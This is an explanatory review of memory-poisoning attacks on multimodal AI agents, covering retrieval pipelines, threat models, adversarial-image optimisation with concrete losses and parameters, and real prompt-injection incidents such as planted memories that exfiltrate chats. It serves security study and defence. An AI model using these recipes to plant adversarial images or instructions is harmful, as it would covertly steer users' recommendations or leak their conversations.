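# Memory poisoning in multimodal agents: how adversarial images in a shared memory can steer later recommendations

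## How an agent stores images and reuses them

Memory poisoning is an attack on the records that an AI agent keeps. An AI agent is a program, built around a large language model, that carries out tasks for a user, such as answering questions, searching a catalogue or drawing up a plan. The model on its own retains nothing between sessions, so developers give many agents a memory bank, a store of past text and images that the agent searches when it receives a new request. Anyone who gets misleading material into that store can influence the agent's answers weeks later. In multimodal agents, which handle images as well as text, that material can be a photograph that looks ordinary.

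Agents have a memory bank because a language model can read only a limited amount of text at a time, called its context window. *Mem0* (Chhikara, Khant and colleagues, 2025) argues that longer windows only postpone the problem. Weeks of conversation outgrow any window, and the one remark that matters may be followed by hours of talk about something else. In the paper's example, a user mentions being vegetarian and avoiding dairy, then asks in a later session what to have for dinner. An agent without memory might suggest chicken.

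An agent may also need to remember images. Suppose a shopper uploads a photo of her living room, asks which rug would suit it, and a month later asks the same agent to furnish a home office. The photo probably shows her taste better than anything she has typed, so an agent that retrieves it can give better advice. *Visual Inception* (Qian, 2026), a study of attacks on shopping agents, describes how an attacker could exploit this. The attacker alters the living-room photo so that the software registers it as close to "Brand X furniture", though the shopper still sees a picture of her own room. When she asks for a desk, the agent retrieves the photo and recommends Brand X, even though she never expressed a preference for it.

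### From upload to answer

Bouzidi, Mkpong and Al Faruque (2026), in *Do Agents Dream of False Memories?*, write the basic pipeline down in three steps: storage, retrieval and generation. They treat a conversation as a series of turns. Turn $i$ consists of the user's message $u_i$, the agent's reply $a_i$ and, if there is one, an image $x_i$, which is a grid of $H \times W$ pixels with three colour values each. When the turn arrives, the agent computes

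$$e_i = \mathrm{Encoder}(u_i, a_i, x_i) \in \mathbb{R}^d$$

and adds the result, together with the turn itself, to the memory bank $\mathcal{M}$, which after $N$ turns holds

$$\mathcal{M} = \{(e_i, u_i, a_i, x_i)\}_{i=1}^{N}.$$

The encoder is a neural network that turns text, an image or both into an embedding $e_i$, which is a list of $d$ numbers. In most of the systems that Bouzidi and colleagues tested, $d$ is 1,536. Inputs with similar content receive embeddings that point in similar directions, although no single number in the list has a meaning that people can interpret.

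That a typed question can fetch a photograph is a product of training. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *MuRAG*, an early question-answering system with a memory of captioned images, used a loss of the usual contrastive kind:

$$L_{con} = -\log \frac{\exp\big(f(q)\cdot f(m^{+})\big)}{\sum_{m \in \mathcal{M}_B} \exp\big(f(q)\cdot f(m)\big)}$$

Here $f$ is the encoder, $q$ a query, $m^{+}$ the stored item that answers it, and $\mathcal{M}_B$ the set of items in the current training batch. The dot product of two embeddings is large when they point the same way. Training lowers the loss by moving the query closer to its match than to everything else in the batch. CLIP, the best-known family of image encoders, was trained in the same contrastive way on images and their captions. It appears in nearly every attack on multimodal memory.

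A month passes and the shopper types her request, $q$. The agent embeds it and ranks the stored items:

$$\mathcal{R}(q, \mathcal{M}, k) = \underset{i}{\text{top-}k}\ \ \mathrm{sim}\big(\mathrm{Encoder}_q(q),\, e_i\big), \qquad \mathrm{sim}(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert}$$

$\mathrm{Encoder}_q$ is the encoder for queries, often the same network as before. The function $\mathrm{sim}$ is cosine similarity, which is 1 for two embeddings that point in the same direction and 0 for two at right angles. Top-k retrieval returns $\mathcal{R}$, the set of the $k$ closest items. $k$ is small. Qian's test agent fetches five items, and Bouzidi and colleagues pass three along.

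Suppose the bank holds four images, whose similarities to "furnish a home office" are 0.34 for an office chair, 0.29 for a floor plan, 0.25 for a bookshelf and 0.23 for the living room. With $k = 3$, the living room is not retrieved. Raising its score by 0.03 would put it in the top three and push out the bookshelf. Only rank matters, so an attacker only needs to beat the third-best item. The rule as stated also has no minimum similarity, so it would return three images even if the bank contained only holiday photos.

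The last step produces the reply $r$:

$$r = \mathrm{MLLM}\Big(q,\ \{(u_i, a_i, x_i)\}_{i \in \mathcal{R}(q,\mathcal{M},k)}\Big)$$

A multimodal large language model (MLLM), also known as a vision-language model, is a language model that accepts images as input. The agent's MLLM receives the new request and the retrieved turns, including their images, as one block of context. It does not receive the embeddings, which are used only to choose the items. To work, a poisoned image therefore needs both an embedding that ranks among the top $k$ and content that, as the MLLM reads it, steers the answer toward what the attacker wants.

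The application code does all of this as its developers intended. According to a company explainer from TinyFish, the agent stored, retrieved and used the altered version of Qian's living-room photo as designed. The code typically inserts retrieved items into the prompt next to the user's current words, under a heading or inside a labelled tag. That layout doesn't mark the older material as less reliable.

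### What the bank keeps

The equations assume that the bank keeps the picture itself. Not every system does, and the choice decides what an attacker has to fool.

MuRAG stores raw images. Its encoder merges each image and its caption into one embedding, the search compares that embedding with the question, and the answering stage receives the image patches of the four best matches. Chen and colleagues illustrate the benefit with a question about what hangs on the White House balconies at Christmas. The stored caption reads only "White House during Christmas", but the image shows the wreaths and garlands. Bouzidi and colleagues adapted the design to conversation by storing each turn, unaltered, in a flat list. Because a turn's text and image share an embedding, someone who can change only the image can shift only part of it. To estimate which items a search will return, Bouzidi and colleagues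 model this by taking half the score from the turn's text and half from its image.

NGMemory also keeps raw images but connects them in a graph. In the configuration that Bouzidi and colleagues ran, each new turn becomes a node, and the system links it to up to ten earlier nodes whose embeddings have a cosine similarity to its own above 0.6. A search starts with the top-k ranking, then follows links to neighbours whose similarity to the query exceeds 0.4, going at most three steps deep and visiting at most ten nodes in all. In their example, a search about coffee habits retrieves a photo of coffee being made and, through it, a café photo that would not have ranked high enough alone. The shopper's living room could come up in the same way, through a link to a picture of her desk chair. Because the links depend on embeddings, an altered image would be linked to items whose embeddings are similar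 to its altered one.

Mem0 searches text. In the original 2025 design, a language model (GPT-4o-mini in the experiments) takes the latest exchange, a running summary and ten earlier messages as input and extracts short factual statements. For each statement, the system looks up the ten most similar memories. The model then adds the new statement, merges it into an old one, deletes an old one that the new one contradicts, or does nothing. A variant stores people, places and things as nodes linked by labelled relations such as "lives in". Unlike the links in NGMemory, which record only similarity, these relations record stated facts.

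According to the documentation of Mem0's *multimodal support*, a vision model extracts text and key details from an image, and the system stores them as ordinary memories. If the vision setting is off, the system silently drops the image. In the version that Bouzidi and colleagues tested, one model writes a dense description and another breaks it into self-contained facts. The agent searches only those facts, though an option reattaches the original image when it answers. This design is harder to attack in one respect, because the altered image has to mislead a model that writes prose and not just an encoder. But if the image does mislead that model, the memory bank will contain a false sentence, in plain text, about the shopper's furniture. In principle, the deletion rule could then remove a true statement that the false one contradicts.

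Many systems fall in between. EAA, an agent framework, appends generated image descriptions to the message and embeds only the text. SurrealDB is a database with a memory layer for agents, and the richest setting in its documentation page *Multimodal content* provides for both a CLIP embedding and a caption, so a search can find an image through either one. AUGUSTUS, another system in the tests by Bouzidi and colleagues, bases half its score on embedding similarity and half on the overlap of concept tags. It draws the tags from the turn's text, so an attacker who controls only the pixels can't change them. *TeleMem* (2026) describes a system that groups related entries, has a language model consolidate them before storage, and links the results in a directed graph. Such consolidation might complicate a clean-up, because deleting a bad image would not remove details already included in a summary.

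### Private, pooled and copied

The equations contain a single $\mathcal{M}$ and don't specify whose memory it is. A private bank belongs to one user, and what enters it can affect only that user's answers. A pooled bank holds many users' uploads, and every request searches all of them. A furniture shop might run one so that photos of past customers' finished rooms inform advice to new customers. Users can also have private banks into which the same public picture, from a web page or a popular post, is copied thousands of times across the platform. Pooled banks and copied content both count as shared memory, since one person's upload can reach another person's answers. An operator can delete an item from a pooled bank once, but has to find copies in private banks one by one. Qian's threat model covers attackers who poison their own memory, cross-user attacks through shared content, and platform-wide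 attacks.

### How much an image may change

An adversarial perturbation is a small, calculated change to an input that produces a large change in a network's output. For an image $x$ the attacker adds a pattern $\delta$ of the same dimensions:

$$\tilde{x} = x + \delta, \qquad \lVert \delta \rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon$$

The altered image is $\tilde{x}$. The norm $\lVert \delta \rVert_\infty$ is the largest change to any single colour value, and the perturbation budget $\varepsilon$ is the maximum allowed for that change. Colour values usually run from 0 to 255, so a budget of 8/255 lets a value of 200 move to anywhere from 192 to 208.

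Changes too small to notice can shift an image's embedding substantially because they add up across many pixel values. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, MuRAG's input size, has 150,528 values. If one entry of the embedding were a weighted sum of these values with weights $w_j$, then moving every value by $\varepsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign would shift that entry by $\varepsilon \sum_j |w_j|$, which can be large even when each change is too small to notice. Real encoders are not weighted sums, but over short distances they behave enough like them for the method to work, provided the attacker takes many small steps and recalculates the direction at each one.

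Papers in this field often call their perturbations imperceptible, but a perturbation budget alone does not guarantee that nobody will notice the change. Qian used a default budget of 8/255 and had people rate how inconspicuous the images were on a scale of 1 to 5. The average rating was 4.5 at 4/255, 4.2 at 8/255 and 3.4 at 16/255. Bouzidi and colleagues worked at 16/255 and also describe their changes as imperceptible. Qian's ratings do not carry over directly to their images because the two methods shape noise differently.

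An attacker needs an encoder to compute the right direction for $\delta$. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the target's own network, including its weights. In a black-box attack, the attacker can't access the weights and instead optimises the image on a surrogate encoder, a publicly available network, hoping that it will also work on the target, which is known as transfer. Black-box attacks can differ in how closely the surrogates match the target. Bouzidi and colleagues used three CLIP models as surrogates against systems that mostly ran GME, an encoder with a different architecture. Qian's surrogates include CLIP ViT-L/14, which is also the encoder that indexes the memory bank in the main experiments. The two sets of results don't measure the same difficulty, because Qian's attacker has guessed the target correctly.

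### What sets memory poisoning apart

Memory poisoning means placing content in $\mathcal{M}$ so that the agent will retrieve it for later requests and shift its answers towards the attacker's goal. Qian lists three conditions for such an item: unrelated searches don't retrieve it, targeted searches do, and its presence changes the result.

The generation equation helps to distinguish memory poisoning from two better-known attacks. Training-data poisoning corrupts the examples a network learns from, which changes the function $\mathrm{MLLM}$ or the encoder for every user until someone retrains it. Memory poisoning changes neither network. Prompt injection puts instructions into material the model is currently processing, such as a web page or a document, and takes effect in the current session. A poisoned image doesn't need to contain any instructions. Qian stresses that memory poisoning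 leaves no trace in text. This is true of banks that store raw images, but in a bank like Mem0's, the misleading description is text that an inspector could read.

These categories can overlap, because an agent may store an injected instruction, which then takes effect again from memory. Bouzidi and colleagues use "poisoning" only for altering the picture in a turn whose text already describes a real event, and "injection" for introducing an altered picture on a new topic, but both meet the definition above. In practice, the delay matters most. A tester who uploads the living-room photo, asks about the rug and checks the reply may find nothing wrong, because the request the attacker is targeting is still a month away.

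## Who can put a poisoned image into a memory

To steer the shopper towards Brand X, an attacker has to alter her living-room photo and get the altered copy into her memory bank. This is difficult because she took and uploaded the photo herself, and Qian's case study does not explain how the attacker gained access to it. Other studies assume other routes, which matters when interpreting their results because a high success rate is less alarming if the attacker needed write access to the database to achieve it.

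Security researchers state such assumptions in a threat model, a description of what the attacker can see, change and do. In Qian's threat model for the Visual Inception attack, the attacker has an ordinary account and can change the memory bank only by uploading an image. Bouzidi and colleagues, in their attack Lucid, assume that the attacker alters the victim's own images on the way to the agent. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *MemVenom*, target web agents, which operate websites on a user's behalf, and assume that the attacker inserts finished entries into the memory bank before the system goes into use. Schlarmann and Hein (2026), in *Visual Memory Injection Attacks for Multi-Turn Conversations*, assume that the attacker posts an attractive picture online and that somebody downloads it and shows it to a chatbot.

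The image in Schlarmann and Hein's attack affects the model from the context window, where it stays for the rest of the conversation, and no memory bank is involved. The attack belongs in the comparison because an agent that saves images from its conversations would save this one too, and because it is the easiest to deliver.

| Attack | How the image gets in | Access to text | Access to encoder or model | Access to stored items | How demanding |
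|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual Inception (Qian) | The attacker uploads it as an ordinary user | Uses none | Public encoders only, though one of them is the target's | Cannot change them, but the optimisation uses them | Low for a pooled bank, high for someone else's private bank |
| Lucid (Bouzidi and colleagues) | The attacker alters the victim's image at an image host, in a software component or on a web page | None by assumption, but the appendix describes changed captions | Public encoders only | None by assumption, but target selection uses the conversation | High for a chosen victim, lower for whoever visits a web page |
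| MemVenom (Zhang and colleagues) | The attacker inserts entries before indexing | Writes the entries' text | None to the agent's model; optimises on a retrieval encoder | Adds entries and links; the optimisation uses existing ones | High, unless the bank takes in outside data unchecked |
| Visual Memory Injection (Schlarmann and Hein) | The victim finds a public image and shares it | None; guesses the topic of a later question | Full access to the model's weights | No bank involved | Low for open models, high for closed ones |

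### Reaching somebody else's memory

Anyone can upload a picture, but the uploader Qian describes threatens other people only if they share a memory with him. Otherwise, he misleads only his own shopping assistant. Qian reports no experiment in which one user's upload changes another user's recommendation. The tests used a simulated shop with scripted users.

The case study of the living-room photo therefore fits the attacker whom Bouzidi and colleagues describe, not the uploader. They name three places where such an attacker could act. The first is a compromised content delivery network, the group of servers that stores and delivers a site's images. The second is a malicious software development kit, a ready-made component that an app's developers have built in and that could intercept a picture between the camera and the agent. The third is a web page with an already altered image, which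 the agent saves.

Bouzidi and colleagues say that none of these channels requires privileged access. That seems right for the web page but doubtful for the others. Taking over an image host requires a break-in, and getting a malicious component into a popular app requires an attack on the software supply chain. An attacker who can do either could probably do worse things than alter a photo of a meal. Each image also took roughly 10 to 15 minutes to optimise on a single NVIDIA RTX 3090 graphics card. That is feasible on an image host, which keeps pictures for months, but a component between the camera and the agent would have to delay the user's photo or use a much faster method. The web page avoids the problems of access and time, but its owner cannot choose who saves the image or what that person then says about it.

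Schlarmann and Hein plan around this loss of control. Their attacker posts a picture to social media or a stock-photo site and hopes that many people will use it. Half of their 40 test images are random photos from a standard collection, and the other half show striking but little-known landmarks. They chose landmarks because someone who comes across such a picture may well ask a chatbot where the place is. This is the easiest of the four routes to imagine at scale, since the attacker doesn't have to break into anything and one image can reach many users.

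Zhang and colleagues justify direct insertion by pointing out that a web agent's memory may draw on untrusted web pages, user interactions, shared collections and third-party data. These are all plausible routes, but the experiments put the entries straight into the memory graph. An entry that began as a web page would first pass through whatever process the agent uses to save what it sees, which might not preserve the text, picture and links that the attacker intended. The attack also needs a particular visual mark on the page that the agent is viewing when it searches its memory, so the attacker has to plant something both in the memory and on a page that the agent will later visit.

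### Knowing the bank and the next question

A threat model can forbid access that the attack's own mathematics then uses. This happens in Visual Inception. To make the image come up for a chosen topic, Qian minimises a retrieval loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{ret} = -\log \frac{\exp\big(\cos(E(I_{adv}), E(Q))/\tau\big)}{\sum_{m \in \mathcal{M}} \exp\big(\cos(E(m), E(Q))/\tau\big)}$$

Here $I_{adv}$ is the poisoned image, $E$ the encoder, $Q$ a request that the attacker expects and $\tau$ a constant, set to 0.07. The formula works like the contrastive loss that trains encoders, except that the attacker adjusts the image and keeps the network fixed. The denominator sums over $\mathcal{M}$, the stored items, but an ordinary uploader cannot read other people's stored items. Qian also takes some of the competing examples for the optimisation from the user's existing memories. An ordinary uploader would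 have to approximate both, perhaps with public photos of rooms and furniture. Qian does not report how much this would lower the attack's success rate.

It may cost rather little. Let $s$ be the cosine similarity between the poisoned image and one request, and let $p$ be the value of the fraction above, which is the poisoned image's share of the total. If the poisoned image counts among the items in $\mathcal{M}$, then

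$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{ret}}{\partial s} = -\frac{1-p}{\tau}$$

The other stored items enter this slope only through $p$. They change how strongly the optimisation pushes the image towards a given request, but not the direction of the push. A bad guess about the bank would mostly make the optimisation put too much effort into requests for which the image already ranks high. The attacker can't use public photos for a final check, because an outsider can't see the fifth-best item in the real bank, which the image must outrank.

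The wording of future requests matters more, at least in Qian's results. The attack optimises each image against 100 sample requests. Half are product descriptions from the target category, 30% are paraphrases that GPT-4 wrote, and 20% are related queries from a log, which a shop has but a customer usually doesn't. With LLaMA-3.2-Vision-90B as the agent's model, Qian reports a memory-attributed success rate (ASR-M) of 82.3% when the sample requests overlap completely with the ones users later make, and 61.2% when the overlap is 30%. ASR-M is the share of recommendations that achieve the attacker's goal and that Qian's checks trace to the poisoned memory. The lower rate is still high, and it is more relevant to an attacker who has to guess what users will ask.

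Lucid requires the attacker to know still more. Bouzidi and colleagues state that their attacker has no knowledge of the memory's content. Yet when they poison an existing conversation, they choose the false content separately for each test question, using the question and its correct answer. They favour pictures whose captions fit a wrong answer and penalise those close to the right one. They also use the text of the user's earlier turns to estimate how well a candidate picture would compete in a search. An attacker following this procedure would have to know what the user had written to the agent, what she would ask later and the correct answer. A malicious component inside the app might have access to some of this information, but the owner of a web page would have none of it.

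In the version of Lucid that plants a new topic, the attacker doesn't need to foresee the question, because the experiment guarantees that somebody will ask it. Bouzidi and colleagues choose the false content by category, such as food allergies or place names, and then have a language model write the test question from that content. Real users might never ask such a question, so the success rates apply only to cases where someone does, and the experiment doesn't measure how often that would happen.

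MemVenom's optimisation also uses the embeddings of existing memory items, to keep marked pages away from ordinary ones. This is a smaller inconsistency, because someone who can insert entries into a collection can often read it too. A similar collection might also serve as a substitute, since this part of the optimisation uses an average distance over all items.

### Knowing the encoder

The attacks in all four papers start from public models, but they depend on luck to different degrees. Qian's 82.3% depends on guessing the target's encoder correctly. When the attacker's encoder differed from the target's, the average over six pairings was 68.8%. No reported test combines an unknown encoder with only partly predicted requests, which is what a real outsider would face. The rate in that case is probably lower than either 68.8% or 61.2%.

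An outsider without access to the system's encoder could probe the system instead. Qian tested this by letting the attacker submit altered images and see each one's similarity score. The attack reached 58.3% after 1,000 queries, while images optimised on several public encoders reached 71.3% under the same protocol without any queries. Probing took about 45 minutes, and optimising on public encoders took about two. Hiding similarity scores from users is sensible, but it would not prevent the main attack, which uses public encoders.

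Schlarmann and Hein's attacker needs full access to the model's weights, which researchers usually consider the most demanding assumption. How hard it is to meet depends on the product. The models they attacked, Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct and LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B-Instruct, are open-weight, so anyone can download them. They also tested the images on fine-tuned variants, which resemble what a company gets when it adapts an open model to its own needs. Attackers don't have this access to closed commercial models. Posting a picture for the whole internet is easy, but an attacker who does so doesn't know which model each viewer will show it to, and therefore which model's weights to use.

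### Control over text

The ability to write text changes what an attack demonstrates more than any other kind of access. An attacker who can write sentences into a memory bank can state the false claim or give an instruction directly, so the image may contribute little.

MemVenom openly allows its entries to contain text, and in the printed examples the recalled text is an instruction to open a page unrelated to the user's task. Zhang and colleagues tested the attack on an agent called SeeAct, run by Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct. When the persuasion came from text alone, the attack retrieved the entry and achieved the attacker's goal in 73.59% of cases. Adding an image with faint lettering and a perturbation raised this to 93.97%. Most of the effect was therefore present without the image. An operator who let strangers write instructions into an agent's memory would have a serious problem even if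 the system ignored images.

Bouzidi and colleagues claim the opposite for Lucid, that the attacker can act only through pixels, but their paper contradicts itself on this point. The main text says that the false caption never appears in the new turn's text, and that a language model generates the stored caption from the altered image. The appendix, however, describes a procedure that replaces the caption along with the picture. In its worked example, the user's dog is a cocker spaniel, but the new caption calls it a Brittany spaniel at both the beginning and the end. A table of test conditions lists an "adversarial image caption" for the attack, which could mean either a caption the model generated from the altered image or one the attacker planted. If the planted captions stayed in place, part of the measured success came from words that an attacker limited to pixels could not have written.

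This ambiguity weakens their claim to have studied a strictly weaker attacker than all earlier work, though the claim would be hard to defend even without it. Their attacker needs less knowledge of the model than Schlarmann and Hein's, but needs control over the victim's own pictures, which neither Qian's uploader nor a person posting to social media has. Knowledge of the model and control over pictures are different kinds of assumption, so these attackers can't all be ranked on a single scale from weak to strong.

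### What has happened in real products

Companies have already tried to use text to get themselves into the memories of real AI assistants. In *Manipulating AI memory for profit*, published in February 2026, Microsoft's security researchers call this "AI Recommendation Poisoning". In links to AI assistants from 60 days of email traffic, they found more than 50 different prompts that attempted this, from 31 companies in 14 industries. The links were typically behind a button that offered to summarise a page with AI. Clicking it opened the user's assistant with a pre-filled prompt that asked it to summarise the page and remember the company as a trusted source.

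The senders were real businesses rather than criminals, with the same aim as in the Brand X example. They needed no account on a shared system, no encoder and no stolen access, because the user's own click delivered the text. The counts record only attempts, so they don't show whether an assistant saved the claim or later acted on it.

Johann Rehberger, a security researcher, showed in 2024 that an attacker could write to an assistant's memory. In *Hacking Memories with Prompt Injection*, he got ChatGPT to save false facts about its user by having it read material he had prepared. He used a document from a connected drive, a web page and an uploaded image. Later that year he planted a lasting instruction in the memory of ChatGPT's Mac app that made it send the user's later conversations to a server he controlled. OpenAI then blocked the route the data took out of the app. Forcepoint, a security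 company, also relied on text in its 2026 demonstration with a travel assistant.

Rehberger's uploaded image is the closest example in a real product to the attacks in the table, but it worked by prompt injection, using instructions in the picture for the model to read. The attacker did not have to optimise pixels or get the image retrieved by a similarity search. The attack showed that an image could cause a commercial assistant to write something false into its long-term memory, a step that the laboratory studies mostly assume.

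As of October 2026, there appears to be no public record of an optimised image altering the memory of a real user's assistant. Qian worked in a simulated shop, Bouzidi and colleagues used scripted conversations, and Zhang and colleagues confined the harmful actions to pages on their own machines. One likely reason is that an altered photo takes expertise to make and may fail on an unfamiliar encoder, whereas a marketing department needs only a minute to write a sentence asking an assistant to remember it.

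The lack of known cases is only weak evidence that none exist. Microsoft could find its examples because the prompts were readable in the links. An altered living-room photo contains no such prompt, so a search of email traffic would miss it.

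## How a poisoned image is made to come up for a chosen topic

An altered photo in a memory bank has no effect until a search returns it. The shopper's photo shows a sofa and a rug, but the attacker needs it to come up when she asks for a desk. So before the upload, the attacker adjusts the pixels until the image scores well for desk requests on a public encoder.

### Looking like one thing, indexed as another

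This is possible because an encoder discards most of its input. It turns the 150,528 colour values of a small image into perhaps 1,536 numbers, so a vast number of different images must have almost the same embedding, and they need not look alike to a person. The attacker searches the images within the perturbation budget of the living-room photo for one whose embedding is close to that of "home office furniture".

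Real matches between pictures and words are also fairly weak, because contrastive training only requires a picture to be closer to its own caption than to the other captions in the batch. A photo of a desk and the word "desk" can stay far apart as long as everything else is farther away. Zhang, Jha and colleagues (2023) showed in *Adversarial Illusions in Multi-Modal Embeddings* that a perturbed image can be closer to an unrelated text than related pictures and texts are to each other. In one demonstration, they perturbed a picture of a Magritte painting to match the sentence "Everything we see hides another thing". The picture still looked like the painting, but programs given its embedding generated text and images based on the sentence.

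Dou, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Attacks to Multi-Modal Models*, measured how close such a match can get when the attacker knows the encoder, here ImageBind. Their attack, CrossFire, has an image generator draw the target text, "A huge tiger", then perturbs an ordinary photo until its embedding resembles that of the drawing. For 100 ImageNet photos, the average cosine similarity to the drawing rose from 0.42 to 0.64 at a perturbation budget of 1/255, and to 0.92 at 8/255. They also ran the method of Zhang, Jha and colleagues, which matches the photo to the text directly, and similarity to the text rose from 0.03 to 0.86 at 8/255.

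Although the two methods reached similar final scores, they had different effects on BindDiffusion, an image generator that worked from the embeddings. It produced a recognisable tiger for 93% of the CrossFire photos and 49% of the photos matched to the words. A high similarity score therefore does not guarantee that later software will treat the image as the attacker intends. However, a memory bank that answers typed requests ranks pictures by their similarity to the words, so a score of 0.86 would beat almost any genuine photo.

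Researchers then turned from matching to retrieval. In 2025, *MM-PoisonRAG* (Ha, Zhan and colleagues) and *One Pic Is All It Takes* (Shereen, Ristea and colleagues) attacked systems that look up material in a fixed collection before answering. According to Bouzidi and colleagues, *MM-PoisonRAG* needed a false caption alongside each perturbed image, while *One Pic Is All It Takes* used only a single image. A personal memory bank is a harder target in one way, because it keeps growing after the upload. The attacker has to prepare for future requests and for competing items stored later.

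### What Visual Inception optimises

Qian's attack, Visual Inception, looks for the perturbation $\delta$ that minimises a weighted sum of three losses:

$$\min_{\delta}\ \mathcal{L}_{ret} + \lambda_1 \mathcal{L}_{sem} + \lambda_2 \mathcal{L}_{per}, \qquad \lambda_1 = 1.0,\quad \lambda_2 = 0.1$$

The retrieval loss, as before, is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the poisoned image's share of the sum of $\exp(\text{similarity}/\tau)$ over all stored items, with the temperature $\tau = 0.07$. The remaining two losses are

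$$\mathcal{L}_{sem} = 1 - \cos\big(E(I+\delta),\, E(T)\big), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{per} = \mathrm{LPIPS}(I,\ I+\delta)$$

where $I$ is the original photo, $E$ the encoder and $T$ the target concept, such as "Brand X furniture". The semantic loss $\mathcal{L}_{sem}$ is small when the image's embedding lies close to the target concept. It is there because the attacker wants the photo to stand for Brand X and not just for furniture. The perceptual loss $\mathcal{L}_{per}$ uses LPIPS, a standard measure that compares a neural network's internal responses to two images and tracks human judgements of likeness better than a pixel count does. It keeps the altered photo looking like the original.

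The optimisation takes 100 steps. Each step moves every colour value by 2/255 in whichever direction lowers the sum, then pulls back any value that has changed by more than the limit of 8/255. A value can reach that limit in four steps, so most of the steps serve to revise the direction of the changes.

The optimisation does far more to get the photo retrieved than to tie it to Brand X, even though the weights make the retrieval and semantic losses look equally important. When the image's share is 11%, the slope worked out earlier, $(1-p)/\tau$, means the retrieval loss falls at a rate of about 12.7 for each unit of similarity to the request. The semantic loss falls at a rate of 1 for each unit of similarity to the target concept. This imbalance may not matter if the two aims point in nearly the same direction, as they should for a furniture brand and a request for furniture. It would matter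 more for an attacker who wanted a request about furniture to bring up something unrelated.

Qian uses a weighted sum of losses from three public encoders, CLIP ViT-L/14, SigLIP and OpenCLIP, to try to make the attack work on encoders the attacker cannot inspect. The more an encoder's gradient varies over ten random restarts, the less weight it gets. The formula for this sum contains only the semantic loss, and it is unclear how the retrieval loss enters. The paper also gives a "contrastive margin" of 0.3, but none of the printed losses has a margin, so anyone trying to reproduce the attack would have to guess how to include the retrieval loss and the margin.

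### A worked example

The following numbers are invented for illustration. Suppose the bank holds six items and the agent retrieves the top five. For the request "furnish a home office", five ordinary items have similarities of 0.27, 0.26, 0.25, 0.24 and 0.23. The living-room photo scores 0.22 before the attack and 0.31 after it.

| Stored item | Similarity | $\exp(\text{similarity}/0.07)$ | Share before | Share after |
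|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office chair | 0.27 | 47.3 | 23.1% | 17.8% |
| Floor plan | 0.26 | 41.0 | 20.0% | 15.5% |
| Bookshelf | 0.25 | 35.6 | 17.4% | 13.4% |
| Lamp | 0.24 | 30.8 | 15.1% | 11.6% |
| Noticeboard | 0.23 | 26.7 | 13.1% | 10.1% |
| Living-room photo | 0.22, then 0.31 | 23.2, then 83.8 | 11.3% | 31.6% |

The photo moves from sixth place to first, and the noticeboard drops out of the results. The photo's share of the total rises from about 11% to 32%, and its retrieval loss falls from $-\log 0.113 \approx 2.18$ to $-\log 0.316 \approx 1.15$.

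The low temperature magnifies the effect of small differences in similarity on each item's share. At 0.07, each extra 0.01 of similarity multiplies an item's exponential by about 1.15. At a temperature of 1, the photo's share would have risen only from 16.3% to 17.5%, giving the optimisation a weak signal.

The attacker needs the photo to rank in the top five, and the loss is only a proxy for that. The photo enters the top five once its similarity passes 0.23. At 0.235, it would already be retrieved, though its share would be under 14% and its loss still 1.99. The optimisation continues well beyond that point, and the extra similarity leaves a margin in case the shopper phrases her request differently or the system runs a different encoder.

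An increase of 0.09 is modest compared with the 0.83 increase in similarity to the target words that Dou and colleagues recorded on a known encoder, at the same budget as Qian's default. An attacker who knows the encoder should therefore have little trouble getting the image retrieved. The example is closer to the case of an attacker who doesn't know the encoder and has to rely on some of the increase carrying over to it.

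### Requests that nobody has made yet

The worked example has a single request, but the attacker cannot know the shopper's exact words. Qian's optimisation uses 100 sample requests in batches of 16. If every step uses one batch, each request comes up about 16 times during the run. Some requests are deliberately distorted so that the image does not depend on one particular wording.

The mathematics suggests why this should also work for wordings outside the sample. Let $e$ be the embedding of the poisoned image and $q_j$ that of the $j$-th sample request, all scaled to length 1, and let $p_j$ be the image's share for that request. Leaving aside the rescaling of $e$, the direction in which the summed retrieval loss falls fastest is

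$$-\frac{\partial}{\partial e}\sum_j \mathcal{L}_{ret}(q_j) = \frac{1}{\tau}\sum_j (1-p_j)\, q_j$$

This is a weighted sum of the request embeddings, so the optimisation moves the image towards the middle of the sample. Requests for which the image already has a large share get less weight. If all 100 requests concern home-office furniture, a new request about it will probably lie near that middle too. The approach works less well for scattered topics. An image optimised for both desks and beach holidays would lie between the two and might not rank high for either.

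The trigger, meaning what must be present later for the poisoned image to come up, is therefore a topic, whereas in MemVenom it is a visual mark on the page the agent is viewing. A poisoned image must meet three conditions to succeed, which Qian calls dormancy (unrelated requests rarely retrieve it), activation (requests on the target topic usually do) and influence (it changes the answer).

The retrieval loss directly optimises the image to come up for the chosen topic, but nothing in the objective keeps it dormant for unrelated requests. The optimisation never uses such requests, so it can't penalise the image for coming up in response to them. Dormancy would have to be a side effect, since an embedding close to office furniture is probably far from requests about train times. It also depends on the size of the memory bank. If the agent fetches five items and the bank holds five or fewer,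 every search returns the image.

Qian gives no retrieval rate for unrelated or targeted requests, so neither dormancy nor activation is measured directly. The memory-attributed success rate (ASR-M) sets a lower limit for activation because it counts only recommendations traced to the poisoned memory, which the agent must have retrieved. An ASR-M of 82.3% therefore implies that the agent retrieved the image for at least 82.3% of targeted requests, but it sets no such limit for dormancy.

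### More noise and less foresight

An attacker gains little by raising the perturbation budget beyond 8/255, at least on an encoder the attacker knows. In Qian's tests with the 2024 model LLaMA-3.2-Vision-90B, ASR-M was 61.2% at a budget of 4/255, 82.3% at 8/255 and 89.7% at 16/255. The first doubling added 21.1 percentage points and the second added 7.4. Dou and colleagues found a similar pattern for CrossFire, whose success rate on ImageNet photos rose from 76% to 93% and then 98% over the same budgets.

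Success also falls gradually as the sample requests overlap less with the real ones. Qian reports the following ASR-M at a budget of 8/255:

| Overlap | ASR-M |
|---|---|
| 100% | 82.3% |
| 70% | 75.8% |
| 50% | 68.4% |
| 30% | 61.2% |

The paper doesn't define overlap exactly. If it means the share of real requests that were in the attacker's sample, and the success rate on those requests is 82.3% (the full-overlap rate) at every level of overlap, then at 30% overlap they would contribute 24.7 percentage points to the overall success rate. The other 36.5 points would have to come from requests the attacker had not foreseen, so the attack would succeed on about 52% of those. The same calculation gives roughly 55% at 50% overlap and 61% at 70%. On this reading, the attack works for the topic as well as for the sampled wordings, which fits Qian's explanation that CLIP gives related phrases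 similar embeddings. Qian expects a much sharper drop for new product categories or for languages missing from the sample, but gives no figures.

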